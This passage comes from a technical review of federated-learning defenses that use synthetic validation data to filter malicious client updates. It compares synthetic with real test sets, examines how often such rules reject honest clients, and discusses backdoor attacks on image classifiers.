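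When the prompts contained only class names, the newer generators generally produced worse training data. Generators that followed prompts more faithfully also tended to do worse. Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the decline to newer models concentrating on a narrow range of attractive pictures. A newer generator should give a server fewer label errors, because it is more likely to draw what the prompt asks for, but its pictures may cover less of the clients' data.

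The researchers had a language model describe each real training photo in two or three sentences and used those descriptions as prompts. These longer prompts improved the classifiers, but they also made the generated pictures more tightly clustered, with high density and low coverage. A server without real photos couldn't write such descriptions. SD-CSFL uses random attributes instead, which don't come from the clients' pictures.

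The researchers also tested which aspects of the synthetic images were inaccurate. They trained one classifier on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove color and texture, and another that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which contain texture but almost no shape. The gap between training on synthetic and real data was much narrower for the shape-based classifier. Fine detail was also less accurate than coarse detail.

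These faults should matter most for classes that differ mainly in texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work by Geng and colleagues in which barely noticeable artifacts damaged the details that distinguish closely related classes. Bird species and types of tissue under a microscope often differ in such details. For medical images, the evidence is mostly about training. Adding skin images generated by Jin and Li's defended GAN to real ones improved a diagnostic classifier, but Jin and Li didn't test whether the generated images could be used to rank several classifiers correctly.

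### Faces

The most thorough comparison of synthetic and real test sets is in face recognition, which, like fine-grained classification, depends on small differences. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) scored 24 pretrained models on twelve synthetic datasets and seven real ones. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. Each synthetic test used 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs.

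The table lists eight of the synthetic datasets in order of their smallest Fréchet distance from real data. It gives each distance as a range over five real datasets, and each rank correlation as an average over all seven real datasets and four error measures.

| Synthetic dataset | Fréchet distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | 26–58 | 0.65 |
| MorphFace | 32–64 | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 37–68 | 0.77 |
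| Vec2Face | 52–92 | 0.87 |
| Digi2Real | 93–137 | 0.73 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 122–182 | 0.03 |
| SynFace | 125–197 | 0.61 |
| ControlFace10k | 230–352 | −0.52 |

The models ranked in much the same order on the synthetic datasets MorphFace and Vec2Face as on the real datasets. On the strictest error measure, which allows no false matches, the real datasets had average correlations of 0.58 to 0.78 with one another, and MorphFace had an average correlation of 0.79 with them. So synthetic data can replace real test data for some purposes, even on a difficult task.

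Fréchet distance was a poor predictor of which datasets would rank models well. CemiFace is closest to the real data but ranks models less well than Vec2Face, which is much further away. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low distance is necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems too strong, since SynFace ranks models far better than SynMulti-PIE despite being slightly further from the real data.

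The two datasets designed for testing, SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k, did worst. In ControlFace10k, different people look too much alike, so models give high similarity scores to pairs that don't match. In SynMulti-PIE, the scores of matching and non-matching pairs overlap nearly as much for good models as for bad ones. A federated server using a set like this would learn almost nothing about its clients, whatever threshold it set.

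These models also differed from one another more than a server's clients would. They had different architectures and training data, while clients in one round all start from the same weights. Models that differ a lot are easier to rank, so the correlations could be lower for honest clients. A heavily poisoned model would still stand out, but one with a small, targeted change might not.

### Drone pictures

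Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, found one case in which synthetic pictures led to the same choice of model as real ones and another in which they didn't. In the first, four systems had to find road debris in drone pictures. The researchers made 200 synthetic test pictures by editing real drone footage with an image model, Nano Banana Pro. An automatic filter and then a person removed bad pictures, and people drew and checked the labels by hand.

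All four systems scored lower on the synthetic pictures than on 76 real ones, but they ranked in the same order. The best system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 0.742 to 0.667, and the worst system's fell from 0.467 to 0.262. The best system came first in all 10,000 random subsets of 76 synthetic pictures, but the complete order matched the real one in only 71% of them. The lowest-ranked system averaged 1.9 false alarms per picture on the real pictures and 10.2 on the synthetic ones, although it found about as many actual pieces of debris.

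In the second case, four object detectors had to find pedestrians and vehicles. The table gives their average precision, a standard detection score out of 100.

| Detector | Real pictures | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 (1st) | 26.4 (4th) |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 (2nd) | 39.1 (1st) |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 (3rd) | 31.4 (2nd) |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 (4th) | 31.2 (3rd) |

Here all four detectors scored higher on synthetic pictures than on real ones, and the best one on real pictures became the worst. The scores on real pictures are within about 2 points of one another, so that order is uncertain, and Zhi and colleagues didn't compute confidence intervals for this case. The wider spread on synthetic pictures, nearly 13 points, is more worrying for a server because it makes four models of almost equal quality look unequal. If these models were clients, an acceptance rule based on the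 average score could reject three of them.

The second case doesn't isolate the effect of using generated pictures, because the synthetic and real sets also differed in content. The synthetic set showed scenes such as fires, illegal fishing and street vending, while the real set was a general collection of drone pictures. The synthetic images also came from a different generator. However, a federated server would face a similar mismatch, because it doesn't know which scenes its clients photograph.

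The two cases suggest that careful preparation helps, but the debris pictures required real footage from the same kind of drone and a lot of manual work. A server that can get both could probably also collect a small root dataset.

### Data other than images

*Synthics* (2026) generates artificial datasets that resemble problems in physics and uses them to rank model settings. This ranking correlated strongly with the ranking from real data, whereas a ranking from pure noise was essentially uncorrelated with it. Choosing the best setting according to the synthetic data reduced accuracy on real tasks only slightly, partly because many of the top settings were about equally good. Filtering clients has the same advantage, because confusing two good honest models does little harm.

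*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) analyzes theoretically how synthetic data can help estimate a model's error when the real test set is small. This approach suits a server that already has a few trusted examples, as in GuardFed, better than one that has none.

### Choosing a generator without real data

All these comparisons used real test data to judge the quality of the synthetic data, so a server that generates its validation set because it has no real data can't repeat them.

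*SynQuE* (2025) ranks synthetic datasets by their likely usefulness for a task, using unlabeled real samples. These are easier to get than labeled ones, particularly when labeling takes a medical specialist, but in federated learning they too are on the clients' devices. *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation* (2025) trains and tests models across a synthetic dataset and several public real ones that share some of its classes. This would work for classes such as cars or dogs, but not for a hospital's own diagnosis codes, which public datasets are unlikely to include.

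*RoSE* (2025) compares language models as generators of training text for classifiers, without using human-labeled test data. Each language model produces a training set and a test set. The method trains a small classifier on each model's training set, tests it on all the other models' test sets, and picks the generator whose classifier has the highest average score. A server could compare several image generators the same way. However, the generators may share a mistake. If they all draw pickups when asked for trucks, their data will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

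*Beyond Realism* (2026) compares generators on several measures without adding them into one realism score. It groups generators by how many minimum checks they fail. Within each group, it repeatedly simulates the uncertainty in four measures and counts how often one generator is at least as good as another on all four and better on at least one. A generator therefore can't make up for a lack of variety with beautiful pictures.

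A server's best available option may be to simulate a federation on a public dataset similar to its clients' data, poison some of the simulated clients, and generate a validation set the way it plans to. It can then check whether honest clients score better than poisoned ones, which is what the validation set is for, although the result may not carry over to the real clients.

### SD-CSFL's pictures and real photographs

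SD-CSFL directly compares synthetic and real validation data in a defense, which is rare. Alharbi and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 experiments with their Stable Diffusion images and with photographs held out from CIFAR-10. The real photographs gave slightly better results against both gradient manipulation and backdoors, which the researchers attribute to the closer match with the clients' data.

The small difference is encouraging, but it applies to an entropy score combined with a percentile rule, which together tolerate flawed data. Wrong labels have little effect on an entropy score, and the percentile rule accepts a fixed number of clients, so better data can only change which clients are accepted. The rule also compares clients only with each other, so it doesn't matter if every model is less certain about synthetic pictures. A fixed accuracy threshold would have none of these protections.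 Alharbi and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison on the 525 bird species, which Stable Diffusion is more likely to depict incorrectly.

To test privacy, they measured how similar the synthetic pictures are to real ones. The synthetic pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.0032 to CIFAR-10, while a real subset had 0.5714. Mutual information, which measures how much one set of values reveals about another, was 0.0050 for the synthetic pictures and 0.9998 for the real subset. They conclude that the synthetic pictures don't expose sensitive information.

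The same figures also show a distribution gap. The more the validation pictures differ from the clients' data, the less reason there is to expect models to behave similarly on both. The clients' privacy is protected because Stable Diffusion never saw their data, not because the pictures are different, so the pictures would be just as private if they looked exactly like CIFAR-10. Checking for low similarity would be worthwhile if the generator had learned from clients, as in FedGuard, because the check could then reveal copying.

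The size of the gap is unclear because the similarity of 0.5714 for real images comes from comparing CIFAR-10 with 5,000 of its own images. Some of that similarity may come from comparing images with themselves. Comparing two separate samples of real photographs would be fairer, and their similarity could be much lower.

It is also unclear how much of the gap was intended, because the paper and its appendix are inconsistent about whether the pictures are stylized or photorealistic. If the style was deliberate, the comparison with real photographs shows only how well stylized pictures work in place of CIFAR-10, not how well Stable Diffusion can imitate it.

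### What happens when one class dominates

Balance is easier to control than realism because a server that can request samples of a chosen class can request equal numbers from every class. The experiments on FLTrust show why balance is useful.

Cao and colleagues drew a chosen fraction of the 100 root examples from a single class and the rest at random from the other classes. With ten classes, a fraction of 0.1 gives a balanced set, and 0.6 gives about 60 examples of one class and four or five of each other class. The table shows test error in percent, first with no attack and then under an attack designed against FLTrust in which 20% of clients were malicious. "Matched" means the root dataset had the same class mix as the clients' combined data.

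| Dataset | Matched | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, skewed clients | 5 / 6 | 6 / 8 | 8 / 13 | 11 / 90 | 80 / 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11 / 14 | 12 / 16 | 15 / 90 | 16 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 / 20 | 18 / 27 | 21 / 68 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |
| Phone sensors, six activities | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 9 | 7 / 48 | 48 / 48 |
| Colorectal tissue, eight types | 10 / 13 | 11 / 14 | 13 / 89 | 13 / 89 | 89 / 89 |

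FLTrust tolerates moderate skew. At a skew of 0.4, the error under attack is at most 7 points higher than with a matched root dataset. At higher skew, the defense can fail suddenly, and results without an attack do little to predict this. On the tissue images, replacing a matched root dataset with one skewed to 0.6 raises the error from 10% to 13% without an attack, but from 13% to 89% under attack.

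*XFED* repeated the test on Purchase, a dataset with 100 classes of shopping behavior. As the share of the dominant class rose from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%. With 20% malicious clients, the paper's own attack lowered accuracy by a further 8.8 points at 0.1, to 65.1%, and by 17.1 points at 0.9, to 43.1%.

Even the mildest setting in this experiment is far from balanced. Ten of the 100 root examples come from one class, which leaves 90 for the other 99 classes. If those 90 are drawn at random, about 40 classes will have no examples. At the 0.9 setting, at least 89 classes have none. The decline is still more gradual than on the image datasets, so missing classes don't always make the reference update useless.

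### Equal numbers may not match the clients

Alharbi and colleagues also tested SD-CSFL with a validation set of roughly equal classes and with an unbalanced one, using CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients planting backdoors. When client data were non-IID (α = 0.9), the balanced set gave higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate. When client data were IID, there was no significant difference. A likely reason is that models trained on IID data perform about equally well on all classes, so changing the class mix affects their scores in much the same way. With non-IID data, extra images of one class favor the clients that have trained on it most.

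They don't report how uneven the unbalanced set was, so the result doesn't show how much imbalance a server can accept. Either balance itself or the match with the clients' data could be responsible for the result. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class overall, so a balanced validation set also matches the clients' combined data. The FLTrust experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same limitation.

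When the clients' data are unbalanced overall, a balanced validation set can help an accuracy test but hurt FLTrust. Suppose 95% of the scans in a group of hospitals are healthy and 5% show a disease. In a balanced validation set, half the scans show the disease, so a model that calls every scan healthy would score only 50%. It would score 95% on a set that matched the hospitals' data. FLTrust, however, trains on the validation set to produce its reference update. Training on the balanced set would push the model toward diagnosing the disease more often than training on the hospitals' data would, so the reference update could point away from honest updates.

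The server can't easily find out the right mix of classes. It could ask clients for their class counts, but malicious clients could lie, and honest ones would reveal something about their data. A sensible compromise is to generate the same number of samples for each class and calculate accuracy separately for each, so that the server can change the class weights later without generating more data.

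Equal numbers also don't guarantee variety within each class. Zhi and colleagues compared synthetic drone pictures with real ones from the same five kinds of scene. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real pictures of illegal parking but in none of the synthetic ones, although the scenes were otherwise suitable. The synthetic objects were also too large. The smallest size group was defined to contain a quarter of the real objects in each kind of scene, but in three of the five kinds it contained only 0.4% to 1.1% of the synthetic objects. Generating more pictures of each class in the same way wouldn't fix this, and the server would still have almost no way to test how well its clients' models find small objects.

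## When honest clients are rejected

A validation set with almost no small objects can lead a server to reject honest clients as well as miss bad models. If a client's photos show mostly small, distant objects, its model may score badly on the set, and the server may discard the update even though the client followed the training procedure. The true negative rate is the share of honest updates that a defense accepts. In published experiments it ranges from 2% to 100%.

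### How a distribution gap changes a score

Suppose the server scores models by a loss that always lies between 0 and $M$. Let $p$ be the distribution of the clients' combined data and $q$ that of the synthetic validation set, both over labeled examples $(x, y)$. If client $k$'s model has loss $\ell_k(x,y)$ on an example, its expected losses on the two kinds of data differ by

$$L_q(k) - L_p(k) = \sum_{x,y} \ell_k(x,y)\,\big(q(x,y) - p(x,y)\big)$$

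This difference is largest when the model has loss $M$ on every example that is more common in the synthetic data and loss 0 on all the others. The extra probability that the synthetic data give to those examples is the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum|q-p|$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so

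$$|L_q(k) - L_p(k)| \le M \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

$M$ is 1 for an error rate and ln 10 for the entropy of a ten-class prediction. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the bound doesn't apply to it unless the server caps the loss.

The bound is useful when the gap lies in the labels or the class mix. If 5% of the synthetic labels are wrong and the data are otherwise perfect, no model's accuracy can change by more than 5 percentage points. In the earlier hospital example, where 95% of scans are healthy but the validation set is balanced, the distance is 0.45. A model that calls every scan healthy loses exactly that much accuracy, falling from 95% on the hospital's scans to 50% on the validation set.

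The bound is nearly useless for differences in appearance. A stylized painting of a truck would almost never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, so the distance is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any accuracy. Style usually affects a model's accuracy less than the bound allows, but only an experiment can show how much less.

How much harm a gap does depends on whether it affects all clients equally. Let $d_k$ be the change in client $k$'s score when the server switches from real to synthetic data, and split it into the average change over all clients and a remainder:

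$$d_k = \bar d + e_k$$

The common part, $\bar d$, doesn't affect a rule that compares each score with the round's mean, median or percentiles, because the threshold moves by the same amount as the scores. It can affect a rule with a fixed threshold. FedFG rejects models below half the average accuracy, so its rule cancels equal percentage drops but not equal drops in points. No acceptance rule cancels the client-specific part, $e_k$, so an honest client with a large $e_k$ has a bad score, as a poisoned model does.

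### An example with ten clients

Here ten clients have the following accuracies, in percent. Clients G and H are honest but have no examples of some classes.

| Clients | Real data | Synthetic data, same drop for all | Synthetic data, extra drop for G and H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, honest | 90 | 65 | 65 |
| C and D, honest | 88 | 63 | 63 |
| E and F, honest | 86 | 61 | 61 |
| G and H, honest | 80 | 55 | 40 |
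| I and J, malicious | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Mean score | 78.8 | 53.8 | 50.8 |
| Accepted with a fixed threshold of 70 | A to H | nobody | nobody |
| Accepted if above the mean | A to H | A to H | A to F |

If every client's score drops by 25 points, the fixed threshold rejects them all, while the mean rule still judges each one correctly. The mean rule fails when G and H lose another 15 points. This could happen if the generated pictures of the missing classes are harder to recognize than real ones, so that only models recently trained on those classes classify them well. Splitting the scores into two clusters also fails, because it groups G and H with the attackers.

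A fixed threshold of 30 would perfectly separate honest from malicious clients in the last column, but the server can't know this threshold works unless it already knows what honest clients score on its synthetic data. G and H also had the lowest scores among honest clients on real data, so a better generator would reduce their disadvantage without removing it.

### A defense that accepts 3% of honest updates

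Both kinds of failure appear in the results of Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), whose *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* revises their earlier paper on training a generator against the global model. They again used 100 clients, ten per round, but ran every experiment for 200 rounds and tried a much wider range of data splits, from α = 100, which is nearly IID, to α = 0.1, where a client typically has only a few of the ten classes. They also changed the clustering rule to keep the group containing the best-scoring client instead of the larger group.

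The table shows the results without any attackers. Each cell gives the percentage of honest updates accepted, then the final test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and α | FedAvg accuracy | Fixed threshold | Mean threshold | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 99 | 99 / 99 | 79 / 99 | 85 / 99 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99 | 3 / 62 | 61 / 98 | 73 / 98 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 89 | 81 / 89 | 74 / 89 | 78 / 89 |
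| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 88 | 11 / 87 | 62 / 88 | 65 / 89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 85 | 3 / 33 | 36 / 10 | 26 / 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 88 | 3 / 56 | 60 / 88 | 68 / 88 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 69 | 3 / 29 | 57 / 71 | 64 / 73 |

The fixed threshold was the best rule in the first version of the paper, reaching 86% on CIFAR-10 at α = 1.0 with 30% malicious clients. In the revised version it reached 51 to 53% with the same α and share of attackers. On nearly IID CIFAR-10, it accepted only about 60 of the 2,000 updates clients sent during the run. Zafar and colleagues attribute its poor results to the difficulty of finding one threshold that suits every dataset. Their explanation fits a large drop in all clients' scores, since the mean rule, which cancels such a drop, kept full accuracy on the same data.

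The number of honest updates rejected is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model loses. On Fashion-MNIST at α = 1, the fixed threshold rejected 89% of honest updates, but accuracy fell by only one point. On nearly IID CIFAR-10, the mean rule rejected 40% with no loss of accuracy. When clients have similar data, the model can learn almost as much from the remaining updates. Rejection can do more harm when the data are very uneven, because a rejected client may be one of the few that have a particular class.

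Even so, missing data can't fully explain the collapse on Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.1. The mean rule accepted 36% of updates there and ended at 10% accuracy, while the fixed threshold accepted 3% and ended at 33%. A plausible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that updates score higher when they agree with the current global model. If the clients accepted in one round have mostly shirts, the model shifts toward shirts, the generator learns from that model, and clients with mostly shirts score best again.

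These results don't fully match the paper's summary. Zafar and colleagues list avoiding false rejections as one of their three design goals. They report competitive accuracy without attackers at both α = 100 and α = 0.1, and conclude that robustness doesn't reduce normal performance. Their tables support this conclusion for the mean and clustering rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but contradict it for both rules on Fashion-MNIST when the data is split very unevenly, and for the fixed threshold on CIFAR-10 at every α.

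### Perfect detection by rejecting nearly everyone

The fixed threshold had a true positive rate of 100% in every setting with attackers. On CIFAR-10 this means very little, because a server that rejected 97% of updates at random would catch about 97% of the malicious ones. With 10% of clients malicious, a run of 2,000 updates contains about 200 malicious ones, and the fixed threshold rejected all of them along with about 1,750 honest ones. Only about one in ten rejected updates was malicious, the same proportion as among all updates.

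A model can also be ruined when the defense has a high true positive rate and accepts most honest updates. On MNIST at α = 0.1, with 30% of clients flipping labels, the mean rule rejected 88% of malicious updates and accepted 81% of honest ones. The model ended at 11% accuracy, whereas the geometric median, which uses no server data, reached 98%. Zafar and colleagues cite the 88% as a success and compare it with 31% for MultiKrum, but the 31% comes from the random noise attack. Under label flipping, MultiKrum rejected 68% of malicious updates.

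Crude attackers can help honest clients pass the mean rule by pulling down the mean. On nearly IID CIFAR-10, the rule accepted 60% of honest updates with no attackers, 83% with 10% malicious clients and 96% with 30%. If nine honest models score around 90% and one malicious model scores 10%, for example, the mean is about 82%, and all nine honest models can pass. Without the malicious model, the mean is around 90%, and several honest models fall below it and are rejected.

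When 10% of clients are malicious, client sampling accounts for most of the reported 83% acceptance rate for honest updates, because about a third of the rounds include no malicious client. If the rule accepted 60% of honest updates in those rounds and all of them in the others, the overall rate would be about 85%. The rule therefore does the most harm in a federation with no attackers, which is presumably the normal state of most federations.

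### Counting rejections in SD-CSFL

SD-CSFL always rejects a fixed share of clients, so readers can check its reported results with arithmetic. Alharbi and colleagues don't publish this calculation, but it follows from their rule.

With δ = 0.6, the server rejects 18 of 30 clients. If 12 clients are malicious and the server catches all of them, the other six rejected clients must be honest. That is 33% of the 18 honest clients, but Alharbi and colleagues report 17%.

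| δ | Clients the rule rejects | Malicious clients rejected (reported) | Honest clients rejected (reported) | Lowest possible honest share at that detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 of 30 | 75% | 8% | none, since 75% is 9 clients |
| 0.60 | 18 of 30 | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 22 of 30 | 100% | 27% | 56% |

These figures are for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.9. The reported shares of honest clients rejected at α = 0.5, 20% for δ = 0.60 and 31% for δ = 0.75, are also too low.

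A different definition of the false positive rate doesn't resolve the conflict. Dividing six wrongly rejected clients by all 30 would give 20%, close to the reported 17%, but six wrong rejections don't fit the paper's F1 score of 0.89 at δ = 0.6. With all 12 malicious clients caught, that score requires about three wrong rejections. Three of the 18 honest clients is 17%, so the reported numbers agree with each other but not with the published rule.

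The 33% figure is the best case, since it requires the malicious scores to lie at both ends of the range. If all 12 are at the high end, the server rejects half the honest clients. If all 12 lie in the middle, the server accepts only malicious clients. The last case is extreme, but inner product manipulation often produces scores within the accepted range.

The paper also compares the percentile rule with a simpler one that accepts scores within half a standard deviation of the median. At α = 0.9, the simpler rule rejected 93% of malicious clients and only 6% of honest ones. Its reported F1 score is 0.85, below the percentile rule's 0.89. However, with 12 malicious and 18 honest clients, those rejection rates give an F1 score of about 0.92, so the simpler rule did better at this α unless the published score averages very uneven rounds. At α = 0.5 it was clearly worse, rejecting 67% of malicious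 clients and 18% of honest ones.

The median version of SafeFL, which flags half the clients in every round, has the same problem. With no attackers, it should classify about 50% of clients correctly, but Dou and colleagues report 94% on CIFAR-10 and at least 92% on the other four datasets. With 30 of 100 clients malicious, it must reject at least 20 of the 70 honest ones, so its detection accuracy can be at most 80%, but the lowest reported value is 87%.

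SafeFL's clustering version has no fixed quota. Without attackers, it kept 98 to 100% of honest clients, while FLTrust kept 75 to 89% in the same experiments. SafeFL's results here are possible under its published clustering rule.

### What the conformal guarantee covers

Alharbi and colleagues call δ a false-positive budget and say that conformal prediction guarantees it. Conformal prediction compares a new score with a set of reference scores. It requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint probability distribution. A new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the references, so it has about a 60% chance of falling in the outermost 60%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

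The guarantee assumes that honest clients are approximately exchangeable. The method also needs reference scores from honest clients, but SD-CSFL calculates its percentiles from all clients' scores, including the attackers'. When malicious scores fill the middle of the range, the server can reject all the honest clients, which is more than the 60% budget allows.

Without attackers the guarantee holds, but a budget of 0.60 makes it very weak. It allows the server to reject 60% of honest clients per round, so a server that ignored the scores and rejected 60% of clients at random would also satisfy it.

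The guarantee also doesn't limit how often any particular client is rejected. Suppose all 30 clients are honest, and the server accepts the same 12 in every round and rejects the other 18. The false positive rate is 60% in each round, exactly what the guarantee allows. If the server had assigned the datasets at random before training, each client would have had the same chance of ending up in the excluded group, but once the clients had their data, the same 18 would still be rejected in every round.

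### Which clients lose their place

Honest clients are most likely to be rejected when their data differ from both the synthetic set and the other clients' data. A clinic that treats a rare disease may have few examples of common ones, so local training can make its model worse at the common diseases, which make up most of the test. A client with an unusual camera may have examples of every class and still score badly because its images look different.

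Average accuracy can hide the harm of rejecting honest clients. If a disease accounts for 1% of the test scans, a model that never recognizes it loses at most one percentage point. The server could reject every clinic that treats the disease with almost no change in average accuracy, while the model became useless for those patients.

Rejecting honest clients can raise average accuracy. In *FLShield*, Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) tested a defense in which clients check one another's updates on their own real data. In several experiments, it produced a more accurate model than an ideal defense that removed exactly the malicious updates. They explain that FLShield also filters out honest updates that don't generalize well. However, such an update may be the only one from a client whose data includes a rare class.

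Alharbi and colleagues report good accuracy for most methods in the run without attackers, so twelve accepted clients per round are evidently enough to train a good model at α = 0.9. They don't report which clients the server left out, or how well the finished model worked on those clients' data.

A rejected client may also have trouble being accepted again, because in SD-CSFL's basic version it keeps training its old model. If the client has data from only a few classes, its model may become more confident in them, which lowers its entropy below the accepted range. Another client's entropy may stay above the range because it misses the improvements that make everyone else's models more certain. Alharbi and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

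If acceptance were random, each client would have a 40% chance of being accepted each round, and only about 8% of clients would miss any given five rounds in a row. But the scores depend on the clients' data, so the same clients are likely to miss many more rounds. Their eventual return could hurt the global model, because averaging works best when models start from the same weights, and a client that has trained alone for many rounds no longer shares a recent starting point with the others. The version of SD-CSFL that sends rejected clients a slightly noisy global model largely avoids this problem.

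### Weights instead of rejection

The server can give low-scoring clients less weight instead of none. In the last column of the ten-client example, weights proportional to accuracy would give G and H 16% of the total between them, compared with 20% in a plain average and nothing under the mean rule. However, the malicious clients I and J would keep 10%. Squaring the accuracies would cut the attackers' share to 4%, but it would also cut G and H's share to 11%.

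Even 10% is dangerous if attackers can scale up their updates, so soft weights need a limit on update length, as in FLTrust. When Perifanis and Pavlidis ran FLTrust, every honest client kept some influence, yet the backdoor rarely worked. However, FLTrust can exclude clients completely. In Dou and colleagues' experiments without attackers, it excluded 11 to 25% of honest clients.

SafeFL's median version also weights clients in inverse proportion to their loss, but it excludes every client above the median loss, so an honest client just above the median still contributes nothing.

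### Scores for each class

A single average depends on both how well a model handles each class and how common each class is in the test. Scoring each class separately avoids this. In FLShield, each client acting as a validator measures how much a model reduces the loss on each class compared with the previous global model. The server averages these results over the validators, scores each model by its worst class, and keeps the better half of the models.

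In Kabir and colleagues' tests, validators' class-by-class results hardly depended on which class dominated their data. Each validator's dominant class made up half its data. The average distance between reports was 0.0126 for validators with the same dominant class and 0.0128 for validators with different ones. A server that scores each class separately should likewise be less sensitive to the class mix of its synthetic set.

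Comparing each model with the previous global model also helps because both are tested on the same images. If a generated image is hard for every model, much of the effect cancels out in the comparison, even with a fixed threshold. This wouldn't help Zafar and colleagues, whose generator produces images that the previous global model already assigns to the requested class.

The defense worked better when the server ranked models by their worst class instead of their average across classes. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of clients relabeling one class as another, the final model recognized 83.6% of the attacked class with worst-class ranking and 73.0% with average ranking. However, worst-class ranking seems particularly unfair to an honest client that has no examples of some class.

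FLShield reduces this problem by mixing updates before testing them. In one version, each tested model takes 25% of its update from one client and 75% from other clients whose updates point in a similar direction. If the first client has no examples of trucks, the mixed model can still gain some knowledge of trucks from the others' updates. When Kabir and colleagues tested the clients' models without mixing, the defense failed.

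FLShield still has a quota, and its reported rates fit it. This version rejected all malicious clients and accepted 86.67% of honest ones, as it would if it kept 13 of 25 clients and ten were malicious. All these results come from real data held by clients, so they show that scoring by class can work, but not that it works with generated images.

### Calibrating on clients known to be honest

If the server trusts $m$ clients, for example because it runs them itself, it can use their accuracies as proper reference scores for conformal prediction. It adds the accuracy of the client it wants to judge and rejects that client only if its accuracy is among the lowest $\lfloor \delta(m+1) \rfloor$ of the $m+1$ scores. If the client is honest and exchangeable with the trusted ones, the chance of rejection is at most $\delta$.

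With a budget of 5%, the server needs at least 19 trusted clients, and with exactly 19 it rejects any client that scores below all of them. Attackers can't shift this threshold because only the trusted clients' scores set it. Those scores also reflect the drop that synthetic data causes for all clients, so the server doesn't have to guess where to put the threshold. SD-CSFL, SafeFL, and Zafar and colleagues don't calibrate this way.

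The threshold depends heavily on which clients the server trusts. Suppose the server in the ten-client example rejects every client that scores below the lowest-scoring trusted client. If it trusts only A to F, the threshold is 61%, and G and H are rejected. If it also trusts G, the threshold drops to 40%, which H meets and the attackers don't. If the trusted clients all resemble one another, their similar scores would make the threshold look reliable even though it is wrong for everyone else.

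### Waiting for more evidence

A server can also avoid permanently removing a client over one bad score. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client's update for that round only. They point out that attackers may behave well in some rounds, and that permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

If the errors are random, averaging a client's scores over several rounds reduces them. If they are also independent between rounds, averaging nine scores cuts the standard deviation to a third. The server could then reject only clients whose average score is below the threshold, but it would react more slowly to an attack.

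Evidence suggests that a client's history alone isn't enough to tell whether it is honest. FLDetector, an older defense, predicts each client's next model from earlier ones and flags clients whose models repeatedly differ from the prediction. In Dou and colleagues' experiments without attackers, it wrongly flagged 32 to 48% of clients, depending on the dataset.

Averaging also can't correct a disadvantage that comes from a client's data. A client without pictures of trucks will lack them in the next round too, so more rounds only make its low score more certain. Penalties that grow with each flag, as in FedDetect, are especially risky for such clients.

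## Backdoors and attackers who know the defense

A client that plants a backdoor may pass the validation test every round, even though an honest client with unusual data can fail it repeatedly. The backdoored model misbehaves only on inputs that carry the attacker's trigger, which the server's synthetic images normally don't contain. The server can't add the trigger without knowing what it looks like.

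Cao and colleagues measured this on unevenly divided MNIST digits, using plain FedAvg. In the attack, 20 of 100 clients copied some of their images, added a small pattern to the copies and labeled them as zeros.

| Global model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on digits with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients only | 96% | about 96% (assumed) |
| 20% of clients planting a backdoor | 98% | 0% |

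The assumed figure is based on the pattern having no effect on a model that never trained on it. The 0% follows from the 100% attack success rate, because the triggered test images included no real zeros. A server that compared the two models by clean accuracy would rank the backdoored one higher. Cao and colleagues suspect that the extra copies made the training data more varied and so improved the model slightly.

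Clean accuracy can still help detect backdoor attacks. The malicious clients multiplied their updates by 100 so that averaging wouldn't dilute the backdoor. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same attack reduced clean accuracy to 10%, which any validation set would reveal. A server that tests each client's model would probably notice such a large update on MNIST too. Validation can therefore push attackers toward updates of ordinary size, although an attacker who controls many clients may not need larger ones.

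The fixed threshold used by Zafar and colleagues caught cruder attacks but missed nearly all backdoored updates, probably because a backdoored model can match the previous global model's predictions on every clean image.

FLTrust did much better in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, keeping attack success to at most 3% on all six datasets. It compares the direction of updates instead of the models' predictions, and its rescaling cancels the factor of 100 exactly. But when the root dataset for the phone-sensor task contained only one activity, attack success rose to 34%. A synthetic set with missing classes could weaken the protection in the same way.

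### Does a backdoor make a model less certain?

Alharbi and colleagues argue that clean images can reveal a backdoor through the model's entropy, which SD-CSFL uses as its score. A malicious client minimizes a combined loss,

$$\lambda_c L_c + \lambda_b L_b$$

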